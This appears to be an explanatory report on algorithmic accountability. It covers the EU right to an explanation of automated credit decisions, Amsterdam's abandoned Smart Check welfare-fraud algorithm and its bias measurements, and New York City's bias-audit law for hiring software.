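The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 is the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

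Article 15 lets people see the data an organisation holds about them. If the organisation makes automated decisions, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

Neither article mentions an explanation. Recital 71, which is not binding, lists the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that scholars disagreed over whether the GDPR contained a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed. Article 22 gives some support to the narrow reading, because it repeats the recital's other main safeguards but omits the explanation. In favour of the broader reading, a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who does not know the reasons for it.

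Even courts that required some explanation differed on how specific it had to be. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only how much each factor weighed across all cases, and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court took a similar view in another case. In the loan example, the applicant would learn how much payment history usually matters, but not that a missed payment in March took 120 points off her own score.

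In December 2023, the Court of Justice settled a dispute about who makes the decision, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it held that a score is itself an automated decision when another company "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Until then, a credit agency could argue that Article 22 did not apply to it because it sold scores but refused nobody, and the lender could truthfully reply that it did not know how the agency calculated the score.

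SCHUFA probably matters for the loan example too, although the bank in that example runs the model itself. A loan officer signs the letter, but she sees only the score and applies a fixed cut-off, so the bank would struggle to show that she had made a decision of her own.

The Court of Justice suspended CK's case while it decided SCHUFA, then asked the Vienna court whether the questions still needed an answer. They did, because the SCHUFA judgment had not addressed what an explanation must contain.

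### What the Court of Justice decided

The judges began with the word "meaningful", whose translations differ in meaning across the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch version emphasises usefulness, the Romanian relevance and the Polish importance, while the English and German words can suggest both value and intelligibility. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information has to be both relevant and easy to understand.

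The Court of Justice of the EU reasoned that people need the information mainly to express their view and contest the decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons. It therefore found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15. This largely settled the scholarly dispute, because the right now rests on a binding article and the recital only helps to interpret it.

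The duty falls on the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. It must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the EU, adds that she must also be able to understand how it used them. The explanation must be concise and in plain language. A controller fails this test if it just hands over an algorithm or another complex formula, or if it describes every step in detail. It must explain its model even if the model is complex.

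For credit profiles, the judges suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, though they did not use the term. They said the Vienna court "could" find such information sufficient, which leaves room for other forms of explanation.

The court excluded the formula from the expert's list of what would count as an explanation. CK could obtain the personal data on the list in any case, because the general right of access lets people check that data about them are correct. If D&B had withheld the profile it made for the phone operator, CK could demand that as well. D&B also had to explain why its actual assessment differed from the favourable result it had given her.

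In the loan example, the general right of access may be more valuable than the explanation. The applicant's copy of her data would show the stranger's missed payment. She could then have the record corrected, and claim compensation if the bureau's breach of the GDPR had harmed her. After the correction, the bank could no longer refuse her because of somebody else's debt, though she still would not be entitled to the loan.

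The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that an explanation is true. The Court of Justice answered this together with other questions and did not address it directly. A controller that describes a procedure it never applied breaks the law, but a person who receives only a short letter may be unable to tell that the description is false.

The rules on trade secrets partly make up for this. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the interests must be weighed in each case. A controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data must give it to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. D&B could therefore withhold its formula from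 CK only if an authority or court that had seen it agreed.

### The AI Act's right and the consumer credit rules

Article 86 of the AI Act and the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive also create rights to an explanation. The three rights differ in when they apply and in what the person can ask for.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
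| Applies to | Decisions based solely on automated processing, with legal or similarly significant effects | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | Decisions based on a high-risk system's output, with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful |
| Who must explain | The controller | The lender | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

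Under Article 86, the harm must be to the person's health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers the high-risk uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure, and it includes decisions that a human makes with a system's help. A rejected job applicant could therefore use it even if a recruiter had seriously considered the system's ranking. The GDPR's right might not cover her, because the decision was not solely automated.

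Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right elsewhere. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already covers that. The phrase "only to the extent" could still mean that Article 86 requires what the directive does not, such as an explanation of the system's role in the bank's wider procedure. In practice, the loan applicant loses little if Article 86 does not apply, since the right under the directive requires only that automated processing be "involved" in the assessment.

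People will probably have to wait to use Article 86, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026), the deal behind the amendment also set dates for Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. People who have not been told this have little reason to ask for an explanation.

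### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Austrian Chamber of Labour's office in Brussels, describes Article 22 as a general ban with exceptions and criticises the Commission for wanting to move away from that. Under the reasoning proposed in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a bank that relies on the exception for contracts would not have to show that only a machine could have made the decision. This would make it easier to automate refusals but would not change what the bank has to explain afterwards.

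The member states were reluctant to change the structure of Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi reported in March 2026, in its *Assessment of the first draft*, that the change appeared to have been dropped from their first draft. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* describes a May draft that again refers to a right not to be subject to automated processing, with exceptions. The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October, and White's summary in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* mentions no change to Article 22.

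Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament also has a position. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects it to have one in February 2027. As of December 2026, Article 22 and the ruling on Article 15 both still apply.

Article 15, the source of applicants' right to an explanation, may also change. The February draft discusses letting a controller refuse a request, or charge for it, if it can demonstrate an abusive intention. One example is a person who asks for data only to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation. Somebody who asks for an explanation in order to challenge a loan decision is using the right for the purpose the Court of Justice described, but a bank facing a lawsuit might consider the request abusive.

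### Which techniques could satisfy the ruling

The ruling requires an explanation to accurately describe the procedure "actually applied" and be short enough for a lay person to follow. A bank that uses an interpretable scorecard with eight lines can meet both requirements by printing the lines and the applicant's points. If the model is opaque, the bank needs a post-hoc explanation, and each of the common techniques leaves something out.

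A counterfactual is short and close to what the judges suggested. But if the bank only tells the applicant to pay off €600 in arrears, she doesn't learn which other data the model used, so the bank would also need to list that data. Shapley values cover every input, but the applicant also needs to know whom the bank compared her with. If the bank used LIME, she could object that the bank never applied the simplified model to anyone.

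Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, made a more systematic comparison, but used the AI Act rather than the GDPR. They rated ten techniques that work with any type of model from 1 to 5 on seven properties. ChatGPT-4o supplied initial ratings, and the researchers changed every one after checking the literature. One of the three, a lawyer, worked out which properties each part of the Act requires.

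They read Article 86 as requiring an explanation to include every factor that influenced the output and no others. The explanation must also, on their reading, stay much the same for similar cases, be brief and, to a lesser extent, resist manipulation. A method's overall score is the average of its scores for faithfulness, robustness and brevity. SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, got 5 out of 5 on both measures of faithfulness (1.00), 4 on both measures of robustness (0.80) and 3 for brevity (0.60), for an overall score of 0.80.

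| Technique | What it produces | Score for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | A share of the output for each input | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule that usually holds in similar cases | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | Rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 0.67 |
| CEM | The smallest sets of factors that support or would change the output | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several different counterfactuals | 0.67 |
| ICE | Curves that show how each input affects one person's output | 0.57 |
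| RuleFit | A weighted set of rules | 0.53 |
| Decision tree fitted to the model | A path of yes-or-no questions | 0.46 |
| LIME | A simple model fitted around one case | 0.40 |
| PDP | The average effect of each input across all cases | Excluded, because it does not explain single decisions |

Sovrano and colleagues published only the three highest totals, but the others can be calculated from their ratings and formula. SHAP also scored highest for the duties towards deployers in Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for technical documentation (0.76).

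They warn that the scores "should not be interpreted as proof of legal compliance" and depend on how carefully a company applies a technique. For example, SHAP's top rating for faithfulness assumes exact values, but companies often use approximations. The ratings are also meaningful only relative to the other nine techniques. Because the lowest rating is 1 out of 5, even a technique that failed on every property would score 0.20.

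The ranking did not change when Sovrano and colleagues gave the legal requirements slightly different weights. The ratings themselves seem a larger source of uncertainty. If DiCE had received a 2 for stability instead of a 1, it would have moved into second place with 0.71. The Court of Justice considered it essential that a refused customer understand the explanation, but none of the seven properties measures this directly, and brevity is only a rough substitute.

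The paper's most practical suggestion is that a company keep SHAP results in its technical file and give people simpler rules or counterfactuals. This fits the ruling quite well, because the customer needs a short explanation and an authority that suspects that explanation is false needs more detail to check it against.

### Explanation or justification

Górski doubts that any of these techniques can satisfy the law by itself. Developers built them to find faults in models, and in studies he cites, lawyers who saw the results did not know how to interpret them. A bank that sends such output to a customer may formally comply without giving her anything she can act on, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

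Górski's argument depends on the distinction between how someone reaches a decision and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that leads from them to the result, but she doesn't have to describe the mental process behind her decision. If she relied on an expert, she must do more than report the expert's conclusion. Górski thinks a bank that buys a credit score should meet a similar standard, by giving reasons that refer to the applicant's circumstances, the contract and the law.

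A lender can accurately explain the model that deducts 70 points from anyone who has moved house three times in two years by reporting the deduction. Justifying the deduction is harder, because the Consumer Credit Directive allows lenders to use only relevant and accurate information about a consumer's finances. European data protection authorities have endorsed guidelines under which a company should tell people why it considers each category of data pertinent. Górski notes that Berlin's authority already requires reasons for automated decisions.

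The weakness of his proposal is that a justification can be persuasive but unrelated to why the bank refused the loan. A bank could write that the applicant's debts were too high for her income, which might be true and a good reason to refuse her, when her score had fallen because of her address. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, with logical rules to keep them accurate. Without those rules, this would make the problem worse, because people in experiments readily accepted well-written explanations of wrong answers.

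The ruling guards against invented reasons, since a controller must describe what it "actually applied". It does less to make companies defend their choice of data, although the judges cited the same guidelines, which call for simple ways to explain the "rationale" behind a decision. An applicant needs a faithful account of the model to tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones. She also needs the bank to justify those reasons, because otherwise she learns that moving house lowered her score by 70 points but not why the bank thinks it should.

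### From the ruling to enforcement

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the underlying dispute, so it returned the case to the Administrative Court in Vienna, which still had to determine what D&B must give CK. Other national courts facing the same question must follow the Court of Justice's interpretation.

Regulators are also turning to automated decisions outside credit scoring. Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment* reports that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, has chosen recruitment for its coordinated enforcement in 2027. Authorities would check whether human review is real and whether candidates can exercise their right of access. Penalties can be large. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine against Uber to Article 22.

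CK's case has most of the elements of accountability as Bovens defined it. D&B was the actor, and the data protection authority and the courts were the forums. They questioned D&B's account, judged it inadequate and ordered a better one. When CK asked for reasons only as a customer, D&B could answer with a phrase about "equal weighting". Explanation became part of accountability when a public body could demand one, reject it if it was poor, and check whether a claim of secrecy was justified.

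The weak point was the consequences for D&B. It lost in October 2019, but CK was still trying to have that decision enforced when the court ruled in 2025, more than five years later. By then, her complaint about a contract worth €120 a year had been handled by a data protection authority, a city administration and three courts.

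## Amsterdam's attempt at a fair and explainable welfare check

From 2019, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, an algorithm to choose which welfare applications its staff should investigate. It was far more open about the algorithm than the company that had scored CK, who spent years trying to find out how her score was calculated. The city used a model that people can read, tested it for bias, consulted welfare recipients and gave journalists the code when they asked. In a live pilot, Smart Check still wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city abandoned it in November 2023.

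### What the city wanted to avoid

The city had a recent national failure in mind. Until 2020, the Dutch tax administration used a risk model to choose which childcare and rent benefit claims to check. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* (Çapkurt, 2025), an article on legal protection against risk profiling, reports that the model could select people by nationality. Staff who checked the claims knew that the model had rated them as risky, but not why. Some later said they may have searched the paperwork extra carefully to confirm a high score.

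Under Amsterdam's existing procedure, caseworkers read each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. Smart Check was to take over the first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city mainly wanted to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

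### What the city did before the pilot

The preparations covered most of what guidelines on responsible AI recommend:

- The city assessed the model's likely effects on data protection and human rights, and carried out a separate assessment for AI.
- It tested the model for bias and ran the same test on its own caseworkers, which few organisations do.
- It consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. Çapkurt, who is vice-chair of that commission, identifies Deloitte as the developer of the childcare model.
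- It presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and their representatives.
- It described Smart Check in a public algorithm register and on the welfare application form. Applicants could opt out, but nobody did.
- It gave staff training and a checklist of six questions, so that they would not simply accept the model's verdict.

The City of Amsterdam's own manual on bias, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), warns developers that removing a sensitive input often leaves the bias in place. It gives the example of a school that stops using applicants' nationality in its admissions model but still admits hardly any foreigners, because the model also uses postcodes. The developers of Smart Check therefore left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them.

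Of the bodies listed, only the Participation Council objected. In March 2022, after three meetings, it advised the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it affected citizens' fundamental rights. It considered the use of so much personal data disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to specific inputs, such as year of birth, and to the lack of democratic control.

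The developers removed the inputs they thought might discriminate and continued the project. Openresearch.amsterdam, which publishes the city's account of the project, calls the council's role crucial. That is fair for the choice of inputs, but the council had asked the city to end the project. The 3% figure covers less than the model was meant to find, because Smart Check looked for any application that might be wrong, including honest mistakes.

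### How an explainable boosting machine works

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input. For a yes-or-no question, its general form is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here p is the estimated probability that an application merits investigation, and β₀ is the same starting value for everyone. Each curve fⱼ shows how much input xⱼ adds or subtracts at each of its values. The optional last sum covers selected pairs of inputs whose combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

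The software builds the curves by boosting, which means correcting a model's errors in many small steps. For each input in turn, it fits a very small decision tree to the remaining errors and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that input's curve. After thousands of steps, each input has a single curve that a person can plot and read.

Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, the number of addresses on file, whether she had applied for or received benefits before, and details of her income and housing situation. The city sent an application for further investigation if its risk score was above 0.56.

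In an example with invented figures, the starting value is −0.30. An applicant's assets add 0.25, her four addresses add 0.40, an earlier period on benefits subtracts 0.05, and the other factors add nothing. The total is 0.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.57, so the model flags her. If she had only three addresses and these added 0.20, the total would be 0.10 and the probability 0.52, and the model would not flag her.

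An EBM is the kind of interpretable model Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions, so explaining it doesn't require LIME or SHAP. When two inputs have a joint effect, as income and arrears did in the loan example, an EBM can show that effect as a separate item.

### The first model's errors

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had misjudged some groups more often than others, the model could learn their mistakes. The city admitted that deciding which cases merited investigation was partly subjective. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants.

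The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the results for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for applicants with and without Dutch nationality:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | Flagged applicants ÷ all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
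| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ all who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it saw needless investigations as a burden that every group should bear equally. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on the efficiency of the model's predictions. Comparing flag rates would have been closer to the impact ratios New York City uses for hiring software.

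By the city's chosen measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men also fared worse than women. The caseworkers' errors instead disadvantaged women and Dutch nationals.

The developers tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose past applications had merited investigation, and more to those whose applications had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants.

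For example, suppose that 60 of 100 non-Western cases in the training data merited investigation, against 45 of 100 Western ones. A standard method would count each of those 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the other 40 non-Western cases as about 1.19. Cases that merited investigation would then make up 52.5% of the non-Western total, and corresponding weights would bring the Western share to 52.5% too. Inputs that happen to reveal where somebody comes from would therefore be less useful for the model's predictions.

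After the correction, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share in the city's test, and the model appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality. Men fared no better than before, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants widened.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The fairness measures conflict because the groups had different base rates, meaning shares of applicants who merited investigation. The table does not list these, but they follow from it. Wrongly flagged people made up 13.7% of all Dutch applicants and 25.9% of the Dutch applicants who did not merit investigation. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that 53% did not merit investigation, so 47% did. For non-Dutch applicants the base rate was 60%. In round numbers, the first model did the following with 1,000 applicants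 from each group:

| Result | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |

Call a group's base rate b, its flag rate r and its false positive share s. The other two measures are then:

- False discovery rate = s / r
- False positive rate = s / (1 − b)

If two groups have the same false positive share but different proportions of people who merit investigation, their false positive rates must differ, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. Suppose the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to the Dutch level of 13.7%. Among people who did not merit investigation, the model would still have wrongly flagged 34% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. To equalise those rates at 26%, the city would have had to lower the non-Dutch false positive share to 10.4%, and Dutch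 applicants would then have carried more of the burden.

The other measures do not solve the problem. If both groups also had the same flag rate, their false discovery rates would match too, but their false positive rates would still differ, at 26% and 34%. A model that made no mistakes would score zero on all three error measures but would flag 47% of one group and 60% of the other.

The gaps cannot all close at once while the model makes mistakes. Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim than the arithmetic supports when it writes that reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another. Cutting the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.7% would also have narrowed the gap in false positive rates, from 18 percentage points to 8. The false discovery rate was the measure that worsened in practice. It was already worse for Dutch applicants and became more unequal after the reweighting.

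The base rates themselves depend on the investigators' judgment of which applications were worth pursuing. If investigators were quicker to find fault with a foreigner's paperwork, their bias accounts for some of the difference between 47% and 60%, and it also affects every measure in the first table that counts mistakes.

### The pilot of 2023

During the pilot, Smart Check screened real applications with real consequences. The pilot most likely ran from April to August 2023, since Openresearch.amsterdam and Çapkurt, who worked from the city's evaluation documents, both give those months. *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's public entry on Smart Check, gives April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August.

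The model scored 1,582 applications and flagged 408 of them, or 26%. Caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries. More than half of the cases in the training data had merited investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applications, so the model overestimated how many applications needed investigating.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7% of real applications did, and that each kind of case otherwise looked the same in both groups. The odds that a case merited investigation were then 1 to 1 in the training data but about 0.075 to 1 among real applications. A score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1, and multiplying these by 0.075 gives a real probability of only about 9%. For a real probability of 56%, the threshold would have had to be about 0.94.

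Lighthouse Reports also thinks that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants. The journalists found a similar disadvantage for applicants with children, which the city had not looked for. Caseworkers had also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, but nobody has established why the model did.

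Some of the reversal may have been chance. If half of the 408 flags were wrong, and equal numbers of men and women had applied, a 22% difference would mean that 112 women and 92 men were wrongly flagged. A gap of that size would appear about one time in seven even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men. This fits the city's view that its bias analysis was inconclusive. It also means the pilot was too small to show that the model was unbiased.

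Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. It also reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare how the two treated the same applications. The claimed improvement is therefore hard to verify.

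Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the elected city council in November that he was stopping the project because he could not rule out discrimination with certainty. Çapkurt objects that nobody can rule out bias with certainty, and that the city should have asked how much bias was acceptable. The project manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months of testing. After a technical briefing, the council agreed to the alderman's decision on 17 April 2024.

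### What people could and could not read from the model

The model's form let journalists and staff see which details affected a score. Journalists built an imaginary welfare applicant and saw how each detail changed her score. Staff who reviewed a flagged application received the three data points that had mattered most and used a checklist to consider whether these clearly pointed to a problem. Staff in the childcare scandal had known only that a claim was risky. The Participation Council could object to year of birth as an input, but it needed only a list of the inputs to do so, which a developer can supply for any model.

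None of this revealed the bias. A curve may show that a fourth address adds 0.20 to the score, but not whether migrants have more addresses than other applicants, or whether applicants with four addresses make more mistakes. To find out, the city had to combine the scores with the results of investigations and with applicants' nationality and sex, which the model did not use. It could have done the same analysis if the model had been completely opaque.

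The curves also could not show that the training cases differed from ordinary applications, or that investigators had labelled some of them unfairly. When a model is trained on distorted data, the resulting patterns look the same in its curves as accurate ones, and a reader who does not know the data has no reason to doubt them.

Outsiders therefore needed more than the model. Data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the journalists wrote their own tests, the city ran them on the real data, and the journalists received totals for eight groupings, such as nationality and parenthood. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as probably the first of its kind. It comes close to what Bordt and colleagues recommend, since the people asking the questions designed the tests. The journalists still had to trust the city to run the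 tests honestly, and the city could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

The applicants may have learned the least. The city disclosed on the application form that it was using an algorithm, but Çapkurt could not establish whether the applicants it flagged ever learned why. The right to an explanation that CK won may not have helped them, because staff reviewed each flag, so the decision was probably not based solely on automated processing. However, Dutch case law requires a public authority to be able to explain why it selected someone for a check. With an EBM, the city could have printed the reasons for a flag on a single page.

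### The register entry

Amsterdam also described Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, a public website where Dutch authorities list the algorithms they use. The entry explains the model's purpose, the kinds of data it used and the role of staff, and links to the data protection assessment. The city last changed the entry on 10 September 2025, almost two years after the alderman's decision.

The entry marks Smart Check as "out of use" but does not report how the pilot ended. It still describes the pilot in the present tense and states that the city will decide afterwards whether the new method is better. It also still claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than a member of staff. Someone who relied on the entry would conclude that the city had built a fair and effective algorithm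 and stopped using it without giving a reason.

This matters because the register is the most accessible source. The city published its evaluation in council documents and gave journalists far more than most authorities would, but a welfare recipient who wants to know what happened is unlikely to read council papers or a technical analysis. Updating the entry would take a few sentences.

The register has wider gaps. The Dutch government opened the national version in December 2022, and taking part is voluntary. It listed 1,074 algorithms on 4 September 2025, according to *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025), a study of the ten largest Dutch cities for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Amsterdam had 66 entries, more than any other city in the study. Rotterdam had 18, although its own auditors had identified at least 60 advanced and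 possibly risky algorithms. Breda had none, although it had, without a legal basis, used data on residents of poor neighbourhoods to look for fraud.

Bagchi wants registration and the publication of impact assessments to become compulsory. That would address Breda's missing entry, but not an outdated one like Amsterdam's. A rule would also have to require authorities to record test results and their reasons for ending a project.

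### Three readings of the outcome

One reading is that responsible AI failed, because the city followed the advice and still produced a biased system. Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city, said it had used every available tool and continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". He had warned that reweighting by nationality could leave other groups, such as migrant women, exposed, and that the city would struggle to detect this.

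The evidence supports this reading for the period before the pilot. Three advisory bodies approved the model, the impact assessments did not stop it, and the bias test showed that the correction had worked. The system still failed within months. A test on past applications can show only how a model would have treated those applicants.

On a more favourable reading, the safeguards worked because the city measured the bias, disclosed it and stopped. Smart Check differed greatly from the childcare scandal. It ran for a few months rather than years, staff reviewed its flags, and an alderman had to defend it before an elected council that could question him. Having to answer to the council is accountability in Bovens's sense, and it depended on figures the city had chosen to collect. Groot Wassink said he would have found it hard to justify a biased algorithm to the council, which suggests the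 prospect of questions affected his decision.

But the city could have learned the same thing at less risk to applicants by running the corrected model alongside the caseworkers for a few months without acting on the scores. This would have allowed a direct comparison, and nobody would have been investigated because of the model.

The Participation Council argued that the project should not have begun. It objected to the city profiling people who depend on it for their income, and a better bias result would not have answered that objection. De Zwart suggested that the city look instead for people who are entitled to welfare but do not apply. The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, and the councillor Elisabeth IJmker wondered whether the city could have spent the money on personal contact with residents.

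The difficulty with this position is that the city still needs some way to choose which applicants to investigate. Until 2007 it visited every applicant at home, which treated them equally in one sense but intruded on all of them. Caseworkers also profile applicants when they use their own judgment, and their reasoning can't be inspected the way the model's curves can. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping the project meant choosing to return to a process with its own biases.

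The council's objection is strongest on who should have decided. City councillors first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, after years of development and a year after the welfare recipients had asked the city to stop. Amsterdam's auditors criticised the city's executive, the mayor and aldermen, for leaving such choices to officials. The executive replied formally that October in Gemeente Amsterdam's *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (2023), agreeing to approve high-risk algorithms itself and to discuss with the council how far the city could exclude bias.

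The favourable reading seems the best supported, though only for the decision to stop. The city has not held its caseworkers to the standard it applied to Smart Check. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare decisions but had postponed it several times by June 2025. Meanwhile, caseworkers went on screening applications by the method that the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

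## New York City's law on publishing bias audits of hiring software

New York City requires employers to have certain hiring software tested for bias and to publish the results, whereas Amsterdam tested Smart Check by choice. New York has enforced this requirement, Local Law 144, since 5 July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law has made more than a hundred audits public, but few employers have published one, and outsiders cannot tell which of the others were required to.

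### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, classify or make recommendations about people. It applies when an employer uses the output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion, including early screening.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Under its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, and an interview and a written test 30% each. The law covers the software, but would stop covering it if the employer swapped the weights of the score and the interview.

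An employer that uses a covered tool has three main duties:

- It must have an independent auditor test the tool at least once a year. The auditor cannot have helped to build or sell the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.
- It must publish a summary on its website, with the source of the data, the results for each group, and the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown.
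- It must tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its jobs page is enough.

The notice must include instructions for requesting an alternative selection process, but the employer does not have to provide such a process. The law does not give rejected candidates a right to learn how the tool scored them or why.

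Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. The Rules of the City of New York set the usual amounts at $375, then $1,350, then $1,500. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, assuming one violation a day.

### Calculating an impact ratio

The audit compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It does not have to cover age or disability. For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

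impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 white applicants (40%) and 84 of 300 Black applicants (28%), and no other group has a higher selection rate than 40%. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70.

Under Local Law 144, the employer must publish this figure but can keep using the tool unchanged. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, states that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". It adds that federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply.

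Under one of those bodies of law, 0.70 is a warning sign. US federal agencies use the four-fifths rule, which treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method may be disadvantaging a group. To reach 0.80, the tool would have had to select 96 Black applicants, 12 more than it did. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can prompt an investigation but does not settle whether the employer broke the law. In a small company, it may mean very little. If a tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.75, and selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.

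A high ratio does not prove that a tool is good either. A tool that picked applicants at random would tend to have ratios near 1 in a large sample. Selection rates, like the flag rates in Amsterdam, do not account for who was suitable.

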